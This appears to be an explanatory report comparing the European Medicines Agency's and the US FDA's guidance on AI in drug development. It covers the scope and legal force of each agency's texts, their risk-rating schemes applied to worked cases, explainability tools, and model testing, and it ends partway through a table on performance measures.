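# How the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration approach AI in drug development

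## What have the two agencies published on AI, and how binding is it?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judge whether medicines are safe, effective and well enough made to be sold in the European Union and the United States. The FDA approves drugs itself, while the EMA's scientific committees assess a medicine and recommend a decision to the European Commission, which grants or refuses the authorisation. Both agencies work mostly from evidence that sponsors produce. A sponsor here means the company or institution responsible for a trial or marketing application, or a company that already holds a licence.

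A drug's life has roughly five stages. In discovery, researchers look for a biological target and a compound that acts on it. In non-clinical work, they test the compound in cells, animals or computer models. Clinical trials test it in people, ending with pivotal trials, whose results should decide whether the drug is approved. Manufacturing must produce the same product in every batch. After approval, the sponsor keeps collecting and analysing reports of side effects, which is called pharmacovigilance.

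Companies now use AI at all of these stages, for example to predict whether a compound is toxic, match patients to a trial, measure a trial's outcome, look for flaws in vials or sort side-effect reports. These uses are difficult to regulate because a model's output can become part of the case for approving a drug, even if the model has so many parameters that nobody can follow how it reached its answer. Since 2023 the two agencies have published a handful of documents on the problem, none of which is law.

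### From a discussion paper to joint principles

The FDA published first. In May 2023 it released a discussion paper, *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Development of Drug and Biological Products*. *FDA publishes discussion paper on AI/ML in drug development* (Craven, 2023) notes that the agency had released a companion paper that March on how AI and other advanced techniques would fit into the rules for drug manufacturing.

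In the May paper, the FDA sought advice more than it stated a position, and it described the paper as "not FDA guidance or policy". About half of the paper surveys how companies were using AI or might use it, from choosing biological targets to inspecting packaging. The agency then raised concerns that a model can amplify errors and biases in its underlying data, that it may fail outside the setting in which it was tested, and that its workings may stay hidden because they are complex or because the developer treats them as a trade secret.

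The FDA put its questions to industry and researchers under three headings, which it adapted from an accountability framework by the US government's audit office:

- Governance, accountability and transparency. Which uses most need clearer rules? What does transparency mean here, and what gets in its way? How do developers keep people meaningfully involved, and how do they record changes to a model?
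- Quality, reliability and representativeness of data. How do developers find and manage bias, deal with missing data, protect privacy and make results reproducible?
- Model development, performance, monitoring and validation. How do developers choose a type of model, decide when a more accurate but less explainable one is acceptable, and report how uncertain its predictions are?

Two months later the EMA published its own draft, a reflection paper. Reflection papers set out current thinking on a developing field and have less detail and less weight than a full guideline. The consultation ran from 19 July to 31 December 2023, and the EMA's committees for human and veterinary medicines adopted the final text, *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024), in September 2024. The paper covers each stage of a drug's life, then technical matters such as training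 data, testing and monitoring. The EMA expects most where an error could harm someone ("high patient risk") or where the result strongly affects a regulator's decision ("high regulatory impact").

In January 2025, the FDA responded to its own consultation with a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which it issued for 90 days of comment. While the EMA takes the stages one by one, the FDA offers a single seven-step method for any use within the draft's scope. Sponsors use the method to establish a model's credibility, which means evidence-based trust in how the model performs in one context of use. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering a specific question, so a sponsor who wants to use the model for something else needs to make a new case for it.

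In January 2026 the agencies issued their first joint text on the subject, a short list that the EMA published as *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The ten principles, in brief:

1. Human-centric by design: AI should fit ethical and human-centric values.
2. Risk-based approach: validation, safeguards and oversight should match the context of use and the risk of the model.
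3. Adherence to standards: legal, ethical, technical, scientific, cybersecurity and regulatory standards all apply.
4. Clear context of use: the role and scope of the AI should be plain.
5. Multidisciplinary expertise: people who know the technology and people who know the field of use should both take part throughout.
6. Data governance and documentation: records should show where data came from and what happened to them, and sensitive data need protection.
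7. Model design and development practices: developers should follow good software engineering, use suitable data, and consider explainability as well as predictive performance.
8. Risk-based performance assessment: tests should cover the complete system, including the way people and AI work together.
9. Life cycle management: scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation should catch problems such as data drift, a difference between the data a model meets in use and the data that trained it.
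10. Clear, essential information: users and patients should get a plain-language account of what the AI does, how well it does it and where its limits lie.

Few in the industry would object to these principles, partly because they omit the contentious details. Principle 2 ties oversight to "determined model risk" but gives no method for determining it. Principle 9 recommends scheduled monitoring but suggests no schedule. The principles also set no threshold for adequate performance, don't list what to submit, and don't address whether a model may keep learning while in use. The EMA and the FDA present them as a foundation for later good practice and a guide to where regulators and standards bodies could work together. Sponsors still have to consult each agency's own texts for the details.

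### What each text covers

The most visible difference in scope is drug discovery. The FDA's 2023 discussion paper had sections on finding targets, screening compounds and designing new molecules, though the agency cautioned that some of the examples might fall outside its oversight. The FDA's 2025 draft leaves discovery out and defines "drug product life cycle" to exclude it. The EMA includes discovery, but treats a use as low impact if a poorly performing model would hurt only its developer. If the results are part of the evidence under review, the sponsor should follow the principles for non-clinical work. The sponsor should also check models and datasets for bias against people with less common genetic and physical traits.

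The practical effect of this difference is less clear. If a company uses a model to pick one promising compound out of ten thousand, neither agency has much reason to care how it did so, since later experiments will show whether the compound works. If the company submits the model's toxicity prediction in place of an animal study, that meets the EMA's condition. The FDA's draft very probably applies too, because the model would then support a regulatory decision about safety, and reducing the number of animal studies is the first example use the FDA lists. The joint principles of 2026 match the FDA's wording here, naming the non-clinical, clinical, post-marketing and manufacturing phases but not discovery.

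Many companies now draft documents with language models. The FDA excludes uses that only make operations more efficient, such as internal workflows, resource allocation and drafting regulatory submissions, as long as they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The EMA has no such general exclusion, and it specifically addresses product information, the official documents that tell doctors and patients how to use a medicine. Sponsors may use AI to draft, edit, translate or review these documents, but only under close human supervision. They must also check the documents' quality before submission, because language models tend to produce plausible text that is wrong or incomplete.

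A model used to translate a leaflet could garble the maximum daily dose. Under the EMA's paper, the sponsor should have a check in place to catch such an error, however it rated the risk beforehand. Under the FDA's draft, the sponsor first has to decide whether the translation is mere drafting or could affect patient safety. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure about scope to contact it early.

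The two texts define their scope slightly differently. The EMA covers machine-learning models, whose parameters a computer has fitted to data. The FDA says that machine learning is the most common technique in the field but addresses AI models more broadly. Both texts extend to animal medicines, although the EMA warns that veterinary use needs further consideration. Neither text settles when software counts as a medical device, which separate EU and US rules cover.

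### How much force the texts have

Neither agency has created a duty that sponsors did not have before. The FDA states that its draft, once final, will represent its current thinking and will not bind the agency or the public. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and a sponsor may take another approach that satisfies the statutes and regulations. Each page is currently marked "Draft — Not for Implementation".

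Sponsors will probably follow much of what the FDA recommends even though it is not binding, because the FDA also decides on their applications. A sponsor who prefers a different method has to persuade the agency that it is as good. The same applies to the EMA's reflection paper, which is also not binding.

The EMA's paper does differ in how much binding law it brings in. The EMA holds the sponsor responsible for making sure that all algorithms, models, datasets and data pipelines are fit for purpose. They must also meet the standards in EU legislation, in the EMA's guidelines and in GxP, the good-practice rules for laboratories, clinical trials, manufacturing and drug safety monitoring. These standards, it adds, may be stricter than ordinary practice in data science. It also asks readers to take the paper together with EU law on AI, data protection, cyber security and medicines. (Its list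 includes an AI liability directive that never became law. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.)

A model trained on patient records can retain details about individuals, and an attacker may be able to extract them. The EMA wants sponsors to assess that risk and reduce it where needed. A sponsor could in theory ignore the EMA's advice on how to do so, but the General Data Protection Regulation would still apply to any personal data inside the model, and national data protection authorities would still enforce it. The FDA's draft also rests on binding law, since the US rules on trials, manufacturing and approvals apply whether or not a sponsor uses AI. The difference is that the EMA's advice also rests on general laws that apply far beyond medicines.

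### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The newest of those laws, the AI Act of 2024, has a limited effect on drug development. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs certification by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose on a separate list, such as hiring or credit scoring. These product laws include the law on medical devices but not the law on medicines, and drug development is not on the list of purposes.

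Much therefore depends on whether a model counts as a device. The EMA notes that AI used to manage an individual patient's care may count as one. This can happen within a trial, for instance when software recommends each participant's dose. The EMA does not decide whether a model is a device. A model that only analyses trial data afterwards would normally not be classed as high-risk.

The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company's in-house discovery model easily fits that description. A commercial product that a sponsor buys and uses in a trial is a harder case, because its maker may have intended it for other customers too. Routine manufacturing and side-effect monitoring hardly seem to count as research.

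The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), which represents research-based drug companies, reads the exemption broadly, as covering AI tools that companies use solely for the research and development of medicines. It says most other uses in that area would not be high-risk anyway. EFPIA also argues that existing medicines law and the EMA's own work make further AI rules for the sector unnecessary. The federation has an interest in this reading, but the structure of the Act largely supports its claim about high-risk uses. Its claim about the exemption is weaker because it depends on how broadly the word "sole" is interpreted.

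In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that included later start dates for the high-risk duties. According to the EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting on data and AI, Commission staff were still to study the package's final adopted text and report back on any consequences for medicines regulation.

The same minutes describe a second proposal, the European Biotech Act, which the Commission adopted in December 2025 and Parliament and Council were still negotiating. One article would have the EMA work with the Commission to develop guidance on AI across the whole life of a medicine, and another concerns AI in clinical trials. The regulators expected the Act mainly to affect guidance they were already planning to write.

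### Where things stood in late 2026

The number of applications that involve AI has grown quickly. The FDA counted more than 100 drug and biological product submissions with AI in 2021. At an industry meeting in June 2026, Anindita Saha, an official in the FDA's device centre, said the agency had received over 1,000, compared with one in 2016 (Eglovitch, 2026, in *DIA*). The 1,000 looks like a running total and the 2016 figure like a single year's count, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Most of the submissions concerned cancer drugs. In trials, sponsors were using AI to establish endpoints, select patients and predict outcomes. Saha said the FDA was looking for a way to share more about these cases, but that some of the information is confidential.

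The guidance has moved more slowly. The FDA had received over 1,400 comments on its draft and was still working through them that month, according to Eglovitch's second *DIA* report (2026) from the meeting. Companies had asked mainly for practical examples. In July the US health department's guidance repository still listed the FDA's *Considerations* (2025) as a draft, and the FDA appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026.

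Leadership changes at the FDA may not have helped. The commissioner, Marty Makary, stepped down in 2026, and in December the health secretary announced that Sara Brenner would return as acting commissioner after Kyle Diamantas left, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported. BioPharma Dive's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) found no shift in policy on sponsors' use of AI as of July. It quoted Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official whom the 2025 draft names as a contact, as expecting none. Fakhouri also estimated that even the fastest guidance would take about a year, which is "very slow" for AI. The guidance drafted in 2025 has taken nearly two years.

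Since 16 November 2026, the FDA has used "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents under an executive order that leaves existing guidance in effect as written and creates no new requirement for sponsors (FDA, 2026).

On the European side the reflection paper is final, and the regulators have turned to more specific guidance. Their plan for 2026 to 2028, the EMA's *Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026), comes from a steering group that the agency runs jointly with the heads of the national medicines agencies. It promises a coordinated roadmap for AI guidance, with clinical development and pharmacovigilance as named subjects. In June the group approved a coordinating body to keep the various texts consistent, and the EMA's minutes give the state of each:

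| Subject | Form | Next step, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in clinical development | Guidance | Workshop in early 2027 |
| Computerised systems in trials | Annex on good clinical practice | Mature draft in late 2026 |
| AI in pharmacovigilance | Questions and answers | Public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 |
| AI in manufacturing | Annex 22 to the good manufacturing practice rules | Workshop in July 2026, publication in early 2027 |

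Guidance for non-clinical work was still under discussion. The EMA and the FDA were preparing a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms. The EMA's plan had scheduled it for the third quarter of 2026, but by June the expected date had moved to the fourth. Proposals were also beginning to emerge for AI guidance through the ICH, the international body that harmonises drug rules, but the EMA and its partners agreed that the European texts come first.

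## How does each agency decide how risky a use of AI is?

Both agencies ask for more evidence when a model's mistakes could do more damage, so a sponsor has to estimate that damage before it knows how much evidence it will need. The EMA has two labels and asks whether either applies to the planned use of AI. The FDA has sponsors rate two factors and combine the ratings.

### The EMA's two labels

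In its glossary, the EMA defines a high patient risk setting as one where "errors have consequences for the safety of humans or animals". A high regulatory impact setting has "substantial regulatory consequences", and the EMA's example is a use that affects the primary endpoint of a late-stage trial. The primary endpoint is the main measurement used to judge whether a trial succeeded, such as survival or the change in a tumour's size. A use can have one label, both or neither.

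The EMA's 2023 draft used the term "high-risk" for some uses of AI. The agency changed the wording after the AI Act gave that term a legal meaning, according to *EMA adopts reflection paper on AI/ML in drug development* (Al-Faruque, 2024). A model can therefore be "high patient risk" for the EMA without being "high-risk" under the Act.

The labels depend partly on the stage of a drug's life. Using AI in discovery can be low impact, but the risk rises in non-clinical work when a model helps to design the first trial in humans, because a wrong prediction about safety could injure a volunteer. In early trials, using a model to analyse data is often low risk, but using one to choose a participant's dose or treatment is high patient risk. Early data can also have a substantial regulatory impact if the development programme is small and regulators will have little other evidence, as often happens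 with rare diseases.

In pivotal trials, the EMA is most concerned about models that affect the primary endpoint. It gives both "high" labels to uses that guide indication or dosage, such as software that the official product information recommends to doctors for deciding who should get a drug, or how much. For manufacturing, the EMA uses neither label and refers companies to the general principles of quality risk management.

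The EMA says that risk depends not only on the stage at which AI is used but also on the quality of the data, the context of use and "the degree of influence the AI technology exerts". Regulatory impact depends on how much weight the results will carry as evidence. Sponsors have to assess both risk and regulatory impact themselves for every AI application they use.

### The FDA's seven steps

The steps in the FDA's method are:

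1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Develop a plan to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The first three steps determine how demanding the other four will be.

The question of interest is the specific question, decision or concern that the model addresses. The sponsor then describes the context of use, which covers what it will model and how it will use the output. The sponsor must also state whether other information, such as an animal study or laboratory test, will help answer the same question.

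Model risk is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and the decision leads to harm. It is not a verdict on the model's quality, and an excellent model can have a high model risk if a great deal depends on it. The rating combines two factors:

- **Model influence** is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence on the question.
- **Decision consequence** is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The FDA recommends considering both how severe the harm could be and how probable it is.

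Sponsors rate the two factors independently and then read off the model risk from a matrix, where it rises as either factor rises.

The FDA also tells sponsors to judge the consequence without regard to the model's part in the decision, by considering the question of interest and ignoring the context of use. Otherwise, the model's role could count twice. A sponsor could argue that the influence is low because a doctor will check the output, and that the consequence is also low because the doctor will catch any dangerous mistake. Under the FDA's rule, the doctor's check can lower only the influence.

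The FDA credits these ideas to V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for assessing computer models of medical devices. Engineers wrote it for physics-based models, which might calculate the stress on an implant from known equations. An AI model fits its parameters to data instead, so there may be no such equations to check. The FDA credits the standard only for the first three steps, where this difference matters less because they deal with the decision and very little with the model's inner workings.

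Before the FDA applied the framework to AI, Kuemmel and colleagues (2020) had considered a similar one in drug development, for models that simulate how a drug moves through the body. ACRO (2025), the trade association of companies that run clinical trials for sponsors, asked the FDA to cite their paper.

### The FDA's two examples

The FDA illustrates the three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials was monitored as an inpatient for 24 hours after dosing. Data from those trials showed that some participants were at low risk. The sponsor now proposes to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home.

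The question of interest is which participants can safely do without inpatient monitoring. The answer depends only on the model's output, so the model's influence is high. If the model is wrong, someone could have a life-threatening reaction at home without proper treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. The model risk is therefore high.

Drug B is an injectable medicine in multidose vials. A camera system with an AI model checks the fill level of every vial, and the question of interest is whether the vials meet the specification for volume. A badly filled vial can cause medication errors, for instance if a nurse can't draw out the full labelled amount, or pools several vials to make up one dose. The FDA rates the consequence as high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, so the model's influence is low and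 its model risk is medium.

### Three cases under both schemes

The EMA has not rated Drug A or Drug B. The author applied the EMA's labels to them here, and everything about the third case is also the author's own work.

The Drug A model clearly fits the EMA's definition of high patient risk. It probably doesn't have high regulatory impact, since it is used to decide where participants spend the night and doesn't measure whether the drug works. Its regulatory impact could be high if participants at home report fewer side effects than those in hospital, because the model would then distort the safety data that regulators see.

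Drug B is harder to classify. An error could affect a patient's safety, which is enough to make it high patient risk under the glossary's definition. But the EMA also considers how much influence the model has, and the sample measurements reduce that influence. The EMA doesn't explain how far it must fall before the use is no longer high patient risk.

For the third case, suppose a sponsor is testing a liver drug in a pivotal trial. A model scores the scarring in each participant's biopsy, and the change in score is the primary endpoint. Nobody's treatment depends on the score, so a scoring mistake would not endanger any participant.

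This fits the EMA's definition of high regulatory impact almost word for word. It is not high patient risk, at least if "safety" refers to people whom the error could harm directly. A wrong score might hurt future patients by putting a useless drug on the market, but if that counted, nearly every use with high regulatory impact would also be high patient risk, and there would be little point in having two labels.

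Under the FDA's scheme, the model's influence is high because it alone scores the biopsies. The consequence of a wrong answer depends on how the sponsor words the question of interest. If the question is "How much scarring does this biopsy show?", a wrong answer seems fairly harmless. If it is "Does the drug reduce scarring?", a wrong answer could lead the FDA to approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. This broader question fits the framework's purpose better, and it makes both the consequence and the model risk high.

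In this table, the ratings of Drug A and Drug B in the FDA columns are the FDA's. The rest are the author's.

| Case | FDA: model influence | FDA: decision consequence | FDA: model risk | EMA: high patient risk | EMA: high regulatory impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: who goes home after dosing | High | High | High | Yes | Probably not |
| Drug B: vial fill, with samples measured | Low | High | Medium | Unclear | Probably not |
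| Scoring a primary endpoint | High | High | High | No | Yes |

The FDA gives Drug A and the endpoint model the same rating, but the EMA labels them differently because one could harm people and the other could make the evidence unreliable. The distinction may make little difference to the sponsor, because most of the EMA's stricter expectations apply to a use with either label.

### How well the ratings hold up

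A sponsor can lower the FDA's risk rating without changing the model. If the model isn't credible enough for its risk, one remedy in step 7 is to add other types of evidence, which reduces the model's influence. For example, Drug A's sponsor could add a separate blood test and have a doctor weigh both results. The consequence of a wrong decision would stay high and, judging by Drug B, the model risk would fall only to medium.

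This is reasonable as long as the extra evidence can catch the model's mistakes, but in the Drug B example it would reliably catch only some of them. Suppose the camera misses five underfilled vials in a batch of 10,000, and the manufacturer measures 50 vials. The chance that the sample includes any of the five is about 2.5%. If a faulty machine has underfilled the whole batch, the sample will almost certainly reveal it. The FDA's example has a single rating of low influence for both cases.

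The EMA's scheme has the opposite problem. It has no middle grade and no matrix, so a sponsor that adds an independent check can't tell whether the check has lowered the assessed risk. The definition of high patient risk also doesn't mention how severe or how likely the harm must be, so read literally, it would cover a model whose errors occasionally cause a mild rash.

Neither agency gives numerical thresholds for risk. The FDA asks sponsors to consider probability, but doesn't say whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a life-threatening reaction makes the consequence high. It says the assessment takes expertise and judgment from both sponsors and the agency. A single threshold would be hard to apply to both vial filling and cancer trials, but without one, two careful sponsors could rate the same model differently.

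Health Action International (2023), a non-profit group that works on access to medicines, objected that the EMA's draft did not define "high-risk" or "high-impact". It argued that the EMA could not leave the decision to applicants, who would each interpret the terms differently. It also wanted the EMA to consider how autonomously a system operates when judging risk. The final paper includes definitions, but sponsors still make the assessment, and autonomy is not among the factors listed as determining the degree of risk.

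The drug companies' federation, EFPIA (2024), supported the risk-based approach after the final paper appeared, but asked how the EMA defines and assesses relative risk and called for worked examples from across a medicine's life. A patient-access group also said that the categories are unclear, so they probably are. The EMA had received 1,342 comments on its draft and said that some requests for detail went beyond what an initial paper could cover. It promised to consider them in later guidelines, as Al-Faruque reported.

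Comments on the FDA's draft were more specific. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy pointed out that the draft's examples illustrate risk to patients, not risk to the information behind a regulatory decision. The criticism is fair because scoring an endpoint is one of the most consequential uses of AI in a trial, and the FDA leaves sponsors to work out its risk rating from one example about hospital stays and another about vials.

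CHPA (2025), which represents makers of over-the-counter medicines, asked how to rate a model that informs a decision without determining it. Model influence partly answers this, because such a model must have less influence than one that decides alone, but how much less is a matter of judgment. CHPA proposed a decision tree with examples of low, medium and high risk. The FDA's draft has no low-risk example, which is a particular problem for companies with modest uses that want to know the minimum they must do. The biotechnology lobby group BIO asked the FDA to state that models with little or no risk need no credibility plan, as Al-Faruque also reported.

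Human oversight also makes risk harder to assess. PhRMA, which lobbies for large drug companies in the US, asked the FDA how having a human in the loop affects the risk assessment, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*. If a doctor can overrule Drug A's model, the model should have less influence. But if the doctor nearly always accepts the model's answer, its influence is high in practice, regardless of the trial protocol.

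ACRO pointed out that the FDA doesn't specify how to rate the risk of linked models. For example, one model might measure a tumour on a scan and pass the measurement to another that predicts whether the patient will respond to treatment. The models could be rated separately, as a whole chain, or both ways, and ACRO wants sponsors to choose and explain their choice. This would be convenient for ACRO's members, but a sponsor could then split a risky system into parts that each look minor. Rating at least the whole chain seems closer to the FDA's logic, because the question of interest concerns the final decision.

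The FDA has not answered these points in detail, and any changes to the scheme will have to wait for the final guidance.

### What a high rating leads to

A high risk rating means the regulator expects more evidence and an earlier conversation with the developer. The FDA may request only minimal information about some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may request everything on its list and more.

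The FDA strongly encourages sponsors to contact it early, whatever the risk rating. Eglovitch reported that Anindita Saha repeated this advice in June 2026. At a minimum, the sponsor should bring the results of the first three steps and an outline of how it plans to establish credibility. The FDA then comments on both the rating and the plan. The lack of thresholds is less of a problem because the sponsor's rating is in effect a proposal, and a sponsor that has misjudged its model's risk can find out before it runs the trial.

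The EMA advises developers to contact regulators early whenever an AI system might affect a medicine's balance of benefits and risks. It always recommends contact if the regulatory impact may be high, and says this may be crucial as early as the planning stage. Health Action International wanted to make this contact mandatory, but the EMA kept it as a recommendation. The agency asks for specific, clearly worded questions so that it can answer concisely.

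The route depends on the subject. The main routes are below, including two European ones that EFPIA lists, the Clinical Trials Coordination Group and the Quality Innovation Group.

| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A particular drug in development | Formal FDA meeting, for example before the application to start human trials | Scientific advice from the EMA |
| Technology at an early stage | An early advice meeting, known as INTERACT | EMA Innovation Task Force |
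| Trial design | Center for Clinical Trial Innovation, or the Complex Innovative Trial Design programme | Clinical Trials Coordination Group, before the trial application |
| A method for wider use | Qualification as a drug development tool, or the ISTAND pilot for novel approaches | Qualification by the EMA |
| Manufacturing | Emerging Technology Program, or the Advanced Technologies Team for biological products | EMA Quality Innovation Group |

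In the US, however, companies generally keep the documents on their side-effect monitoring procedures in-house and show them to the FDA on request, for instance during an inspection, so they can complete all seven steps without consulting the agency first. The FDA has an Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program for discussing AI in this field, but companies can't use it to get advice on whether they are complying with the rules.

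## What must a sponsor show about a model?

Both agencies want to know how a sponsor built its model and how well the model performs on data not used to build it. The EMA also prefers certain kinds of model, while the FDA will consider any kind if the sponsor discloses how it works and how it was tested.

### Interpretable models and black boxes

The EMA distinguishes between interpretability and explainability. A model is interpretable if a person can trace exactly how it reached its output, as with a short decision tree. Explainability is a weaker property that requires only some account of the output, often an indirect one. For example, when a neural network is too large to trace, other software can estimate which inputs most affected its output.

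The EMA prefers interpretable models because they make it easier to prevent bias and hold someone accountable. It accepts that some of the best-performing models are black boxes, and sponsors may use one if they can show that interpretable models perform poorly or aren't robust enough. So a sponsor probably has to build at least one interpretable model for comparison. Drug A's sponsor, for example, might try a simple regression on the same laboratory values. If the regression performs satisfactorily, a neural network that does slightly better would not meet the condition as the EMA words it.

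A sponsor that uses a black box should explain why, describe the model's architecture and tuning, report its training and test results, and plan how to manage the risks of not understanding it. The EMA recommends discussing such models in detail through scientific advice or qualification. Qualification is an agency's formal acceptance of a method for a stated use, which later sponsors can rely on. Gabriel Westman writes in *AI in clinical trials* that black boxes also need a stricter test protocol. Westman heads AI at the Swedish medicines agency and sits on the EMA working party that led the reflection paper.

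### What the explanation tools do

The EMA wants sponsors to use explanation tools on black-box models "whenever possible", both for the model as a whole and for individual predictions. It names SHAP and LIME, as well as several kinds of map for models that analyze images.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides a prediction among the inputs, using a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Suppose Drug A's model predicts an average risk of 5%, but 15% for one older participant with a high liver enzyme reading. The model would predict 7% from the participant's age alone and 9% from the enzyme reading alone. Age therefore raises the prediction by 2 percentage points if it is added first and 6 if it is added second, so SHAP gives it the average, 4. The enzyme reading raises it by 4 or 8, so it gets 6. Added to the average risk of 5%, these shares give the participant's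 predicted risk of 15%.

According to *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), these shares are the only ones that satisfy three mathematical conditions, including that they add up in this way. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is too slow for large models, so SHAP software uses faster methods.

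LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simpler model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the patient's real data. The simpler model's coefficients show which inputs most affect the original model's predictions for similar patients.

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The EMA also mentions class activation maps and attention maps, which have a similar purpose. Sponsors should use them to check that the model relies on relevant parts of the image. If the map for a biopsy model highlights a pen mark on the slide, the model has probably learned to rely on an irrelevant feature.

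### How far to trust the explanations

Critics object that these tools can mislead. LIME's simple model may poorly match the black box, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME on synthetic data. For models that read clinical notes, *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) points out that only a few of the top-ranked words affect the prediction much. Many others still get noticeable scores, which readers can easily overinterpret.

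Two studies from November 2026 suggest the tools are imperfect but still useful. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME and a common version of SHAP rely on random sampling, so their scores change from run to run on the same input. But when the researchers grouped patients' ages into bands, the ranking of the inputs barely changed.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on invented triage cases with planted clinical signs that should drive the decision. About half of the words that the tools ranked highest came from the planted signs, compared with a third for a random ranking. The tools also mostly avoided alarming but irrelevant words. A much simpler method, deleting one word at a time and seeing how the output changed, did slightly better than either tool.

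The EMA's position holds up fairly well against this criticism, because the agency relies on testing, not SHAP scores, to show that a model works. It wants tools such as SHAP for review and monitoring. A tool that is right half the time can still reveal that a model depends on something absurd, but its explanations aren't reliable enough to justify sending a particular participant home.

The EMA doesn't specify how stable an explanation must be, or what to do if SHAP and LIME disagree. After a survey of 273 people, its own researchers listed the unsettled question of when models need to be explainable among their three highest research priorities (Taylor, 2026, *Euro Roundup*).

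### What the EMA may ask to see

Stricter rules apply when a use of AI in a trial could have high patient risk or high regulatory impact, and the EMA has not qualified the method for that context of use. The agency may then request:

- the full model architecture
- the logs from development, validation and testing
- the training data
- a description of how the sponsor processed the data.

The EMA may ask for these details when the sponsor applies to run the trial or market the drug, or during an inspection. If the sponsor bought the model from another company, the EMA expects that company to have supplied the details through qualification. This could be difficult for a sponsor that builds on a commercial language model, because the model's maker is unlikely to hand over its training data.

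Developers normally use one dataset to train a model, another to choose between versions, and a third to test the final version. The EMA allows them to use the test set only once. If the model does badly and they revise it, they need a new, independent test set.

If developers keep testing new versions of a bad model, one could eventually pass by luck. Suppose each useless version has a 5% chance of passing. If developers test 20 of them and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

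Even if developers use the test set only once, information about it can still reach them. The same patient may appear in two databases, or the developers may already know how earlier trials turned out. For uses with high patient risk or high regulatory impact, the EMA therefore wants a further test on newly collected data that represent the future context of use. In low-risk settings, Westman says, existing data that the developers have set aside may be enough.

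The EMA also encourages sponsors to publish their models in an open repository before using them in a pivotal trial, so that others can review them. It asks for this only "if possible", and companies that treat their models as trade secrets will probably decline.

### The FDA's plan and report

The FDA states that its draft "does not endorse the use of any specific AI approach or technique". Sponsors have to explain why they chose their type of model, but they don't have to show that a simpler one failed. The FDA asks sponsors to disclose more about their methods when a model is hard to understand.

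Most of that disclosure belongs in the credibility assessment plan, which is step 4 of the FDA's method. The plan has four main parts:

| Part | What the sponsor describes |
|---|---|
| Model | Inputs, outputs, architecture, features and parameters, and the reason for choosing this approach |
| Development data | Where the data came from, how the sponsor processed, labelled and divided them, and why they are relevant and reliable |
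| Training | Learning method and settings, precautions against overfitting, any pre-trained model, and software quality checks |
| Evaluation | Test data, performance measures, uncertainty, limitations and possible biases |

The FDA wants test data to be independent of the development data, for example by coming from a different trial or health system. It is more flexible than the EMA because it allows some overlap if the sponsor can justify it, has no rule that a test set can be used only once, and doesn't specifically ask for newly collected data.

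The FDA is more explicit about human oversight. If a person reviews the model's output, the sponsor should evaluate the person and the model together. Drug A's sponsor would have to test whether doctors catch the model's mistakes.

Sponsors that deal with both agencies also need to be careful with the word "validation". When describing model development, the EMA uses it to mean choosing between versions of the model. The FDA calls that "tuning" and avoids using "validation" in this sense.

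In step 5 the sponsor carries out the plan, and in step 6 it writes a credibility assessment report with the results and any departures from the plan. The sponsor may submit this report to the FDA or keep it and produce it on request, for instance during an inspection. The FDA wants to discuss with the sponsor early which option applies.

Tala Fakhouri, the former FDA official, said the "tricky" part is AI uses that don't appear in a submission but that inspectors may examine. She said more guidance on these uses would help, particularly for trial operations and manufacturing (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*).

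In step 7 the sponsor and the FDA consider whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If its credibility falls short, there are five possible outcomes:

1. The sponsor adds other types of evidence, which reduces the model's influence.
2. The sponsor tests the model more rigorously or adds development data.
3. The sponsor introduces controls to reduce the risk.
4. The sponsor changes the modelling approach.
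5. The sponsor rejects or revises the context of use.

The FDA doesn't set a minimum level of performance, although it wants stricter criteria for high-risk models. The EMA recommends that sponsors set their own thresholds in advance, but doesn't suggest any values.

### Why accuracy can mislead

The choice of performance measure matters a great deal when an event is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a serious reaction. One model correctly identifies 8 of them and wrongly flags 20 others. A second model predicts that nobody will have a reaction.

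| Measure | Model | "No reaction" for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of reactions found) | 80% | 0% |
| Matthews correlation | About 0.47 | 0, by convention |

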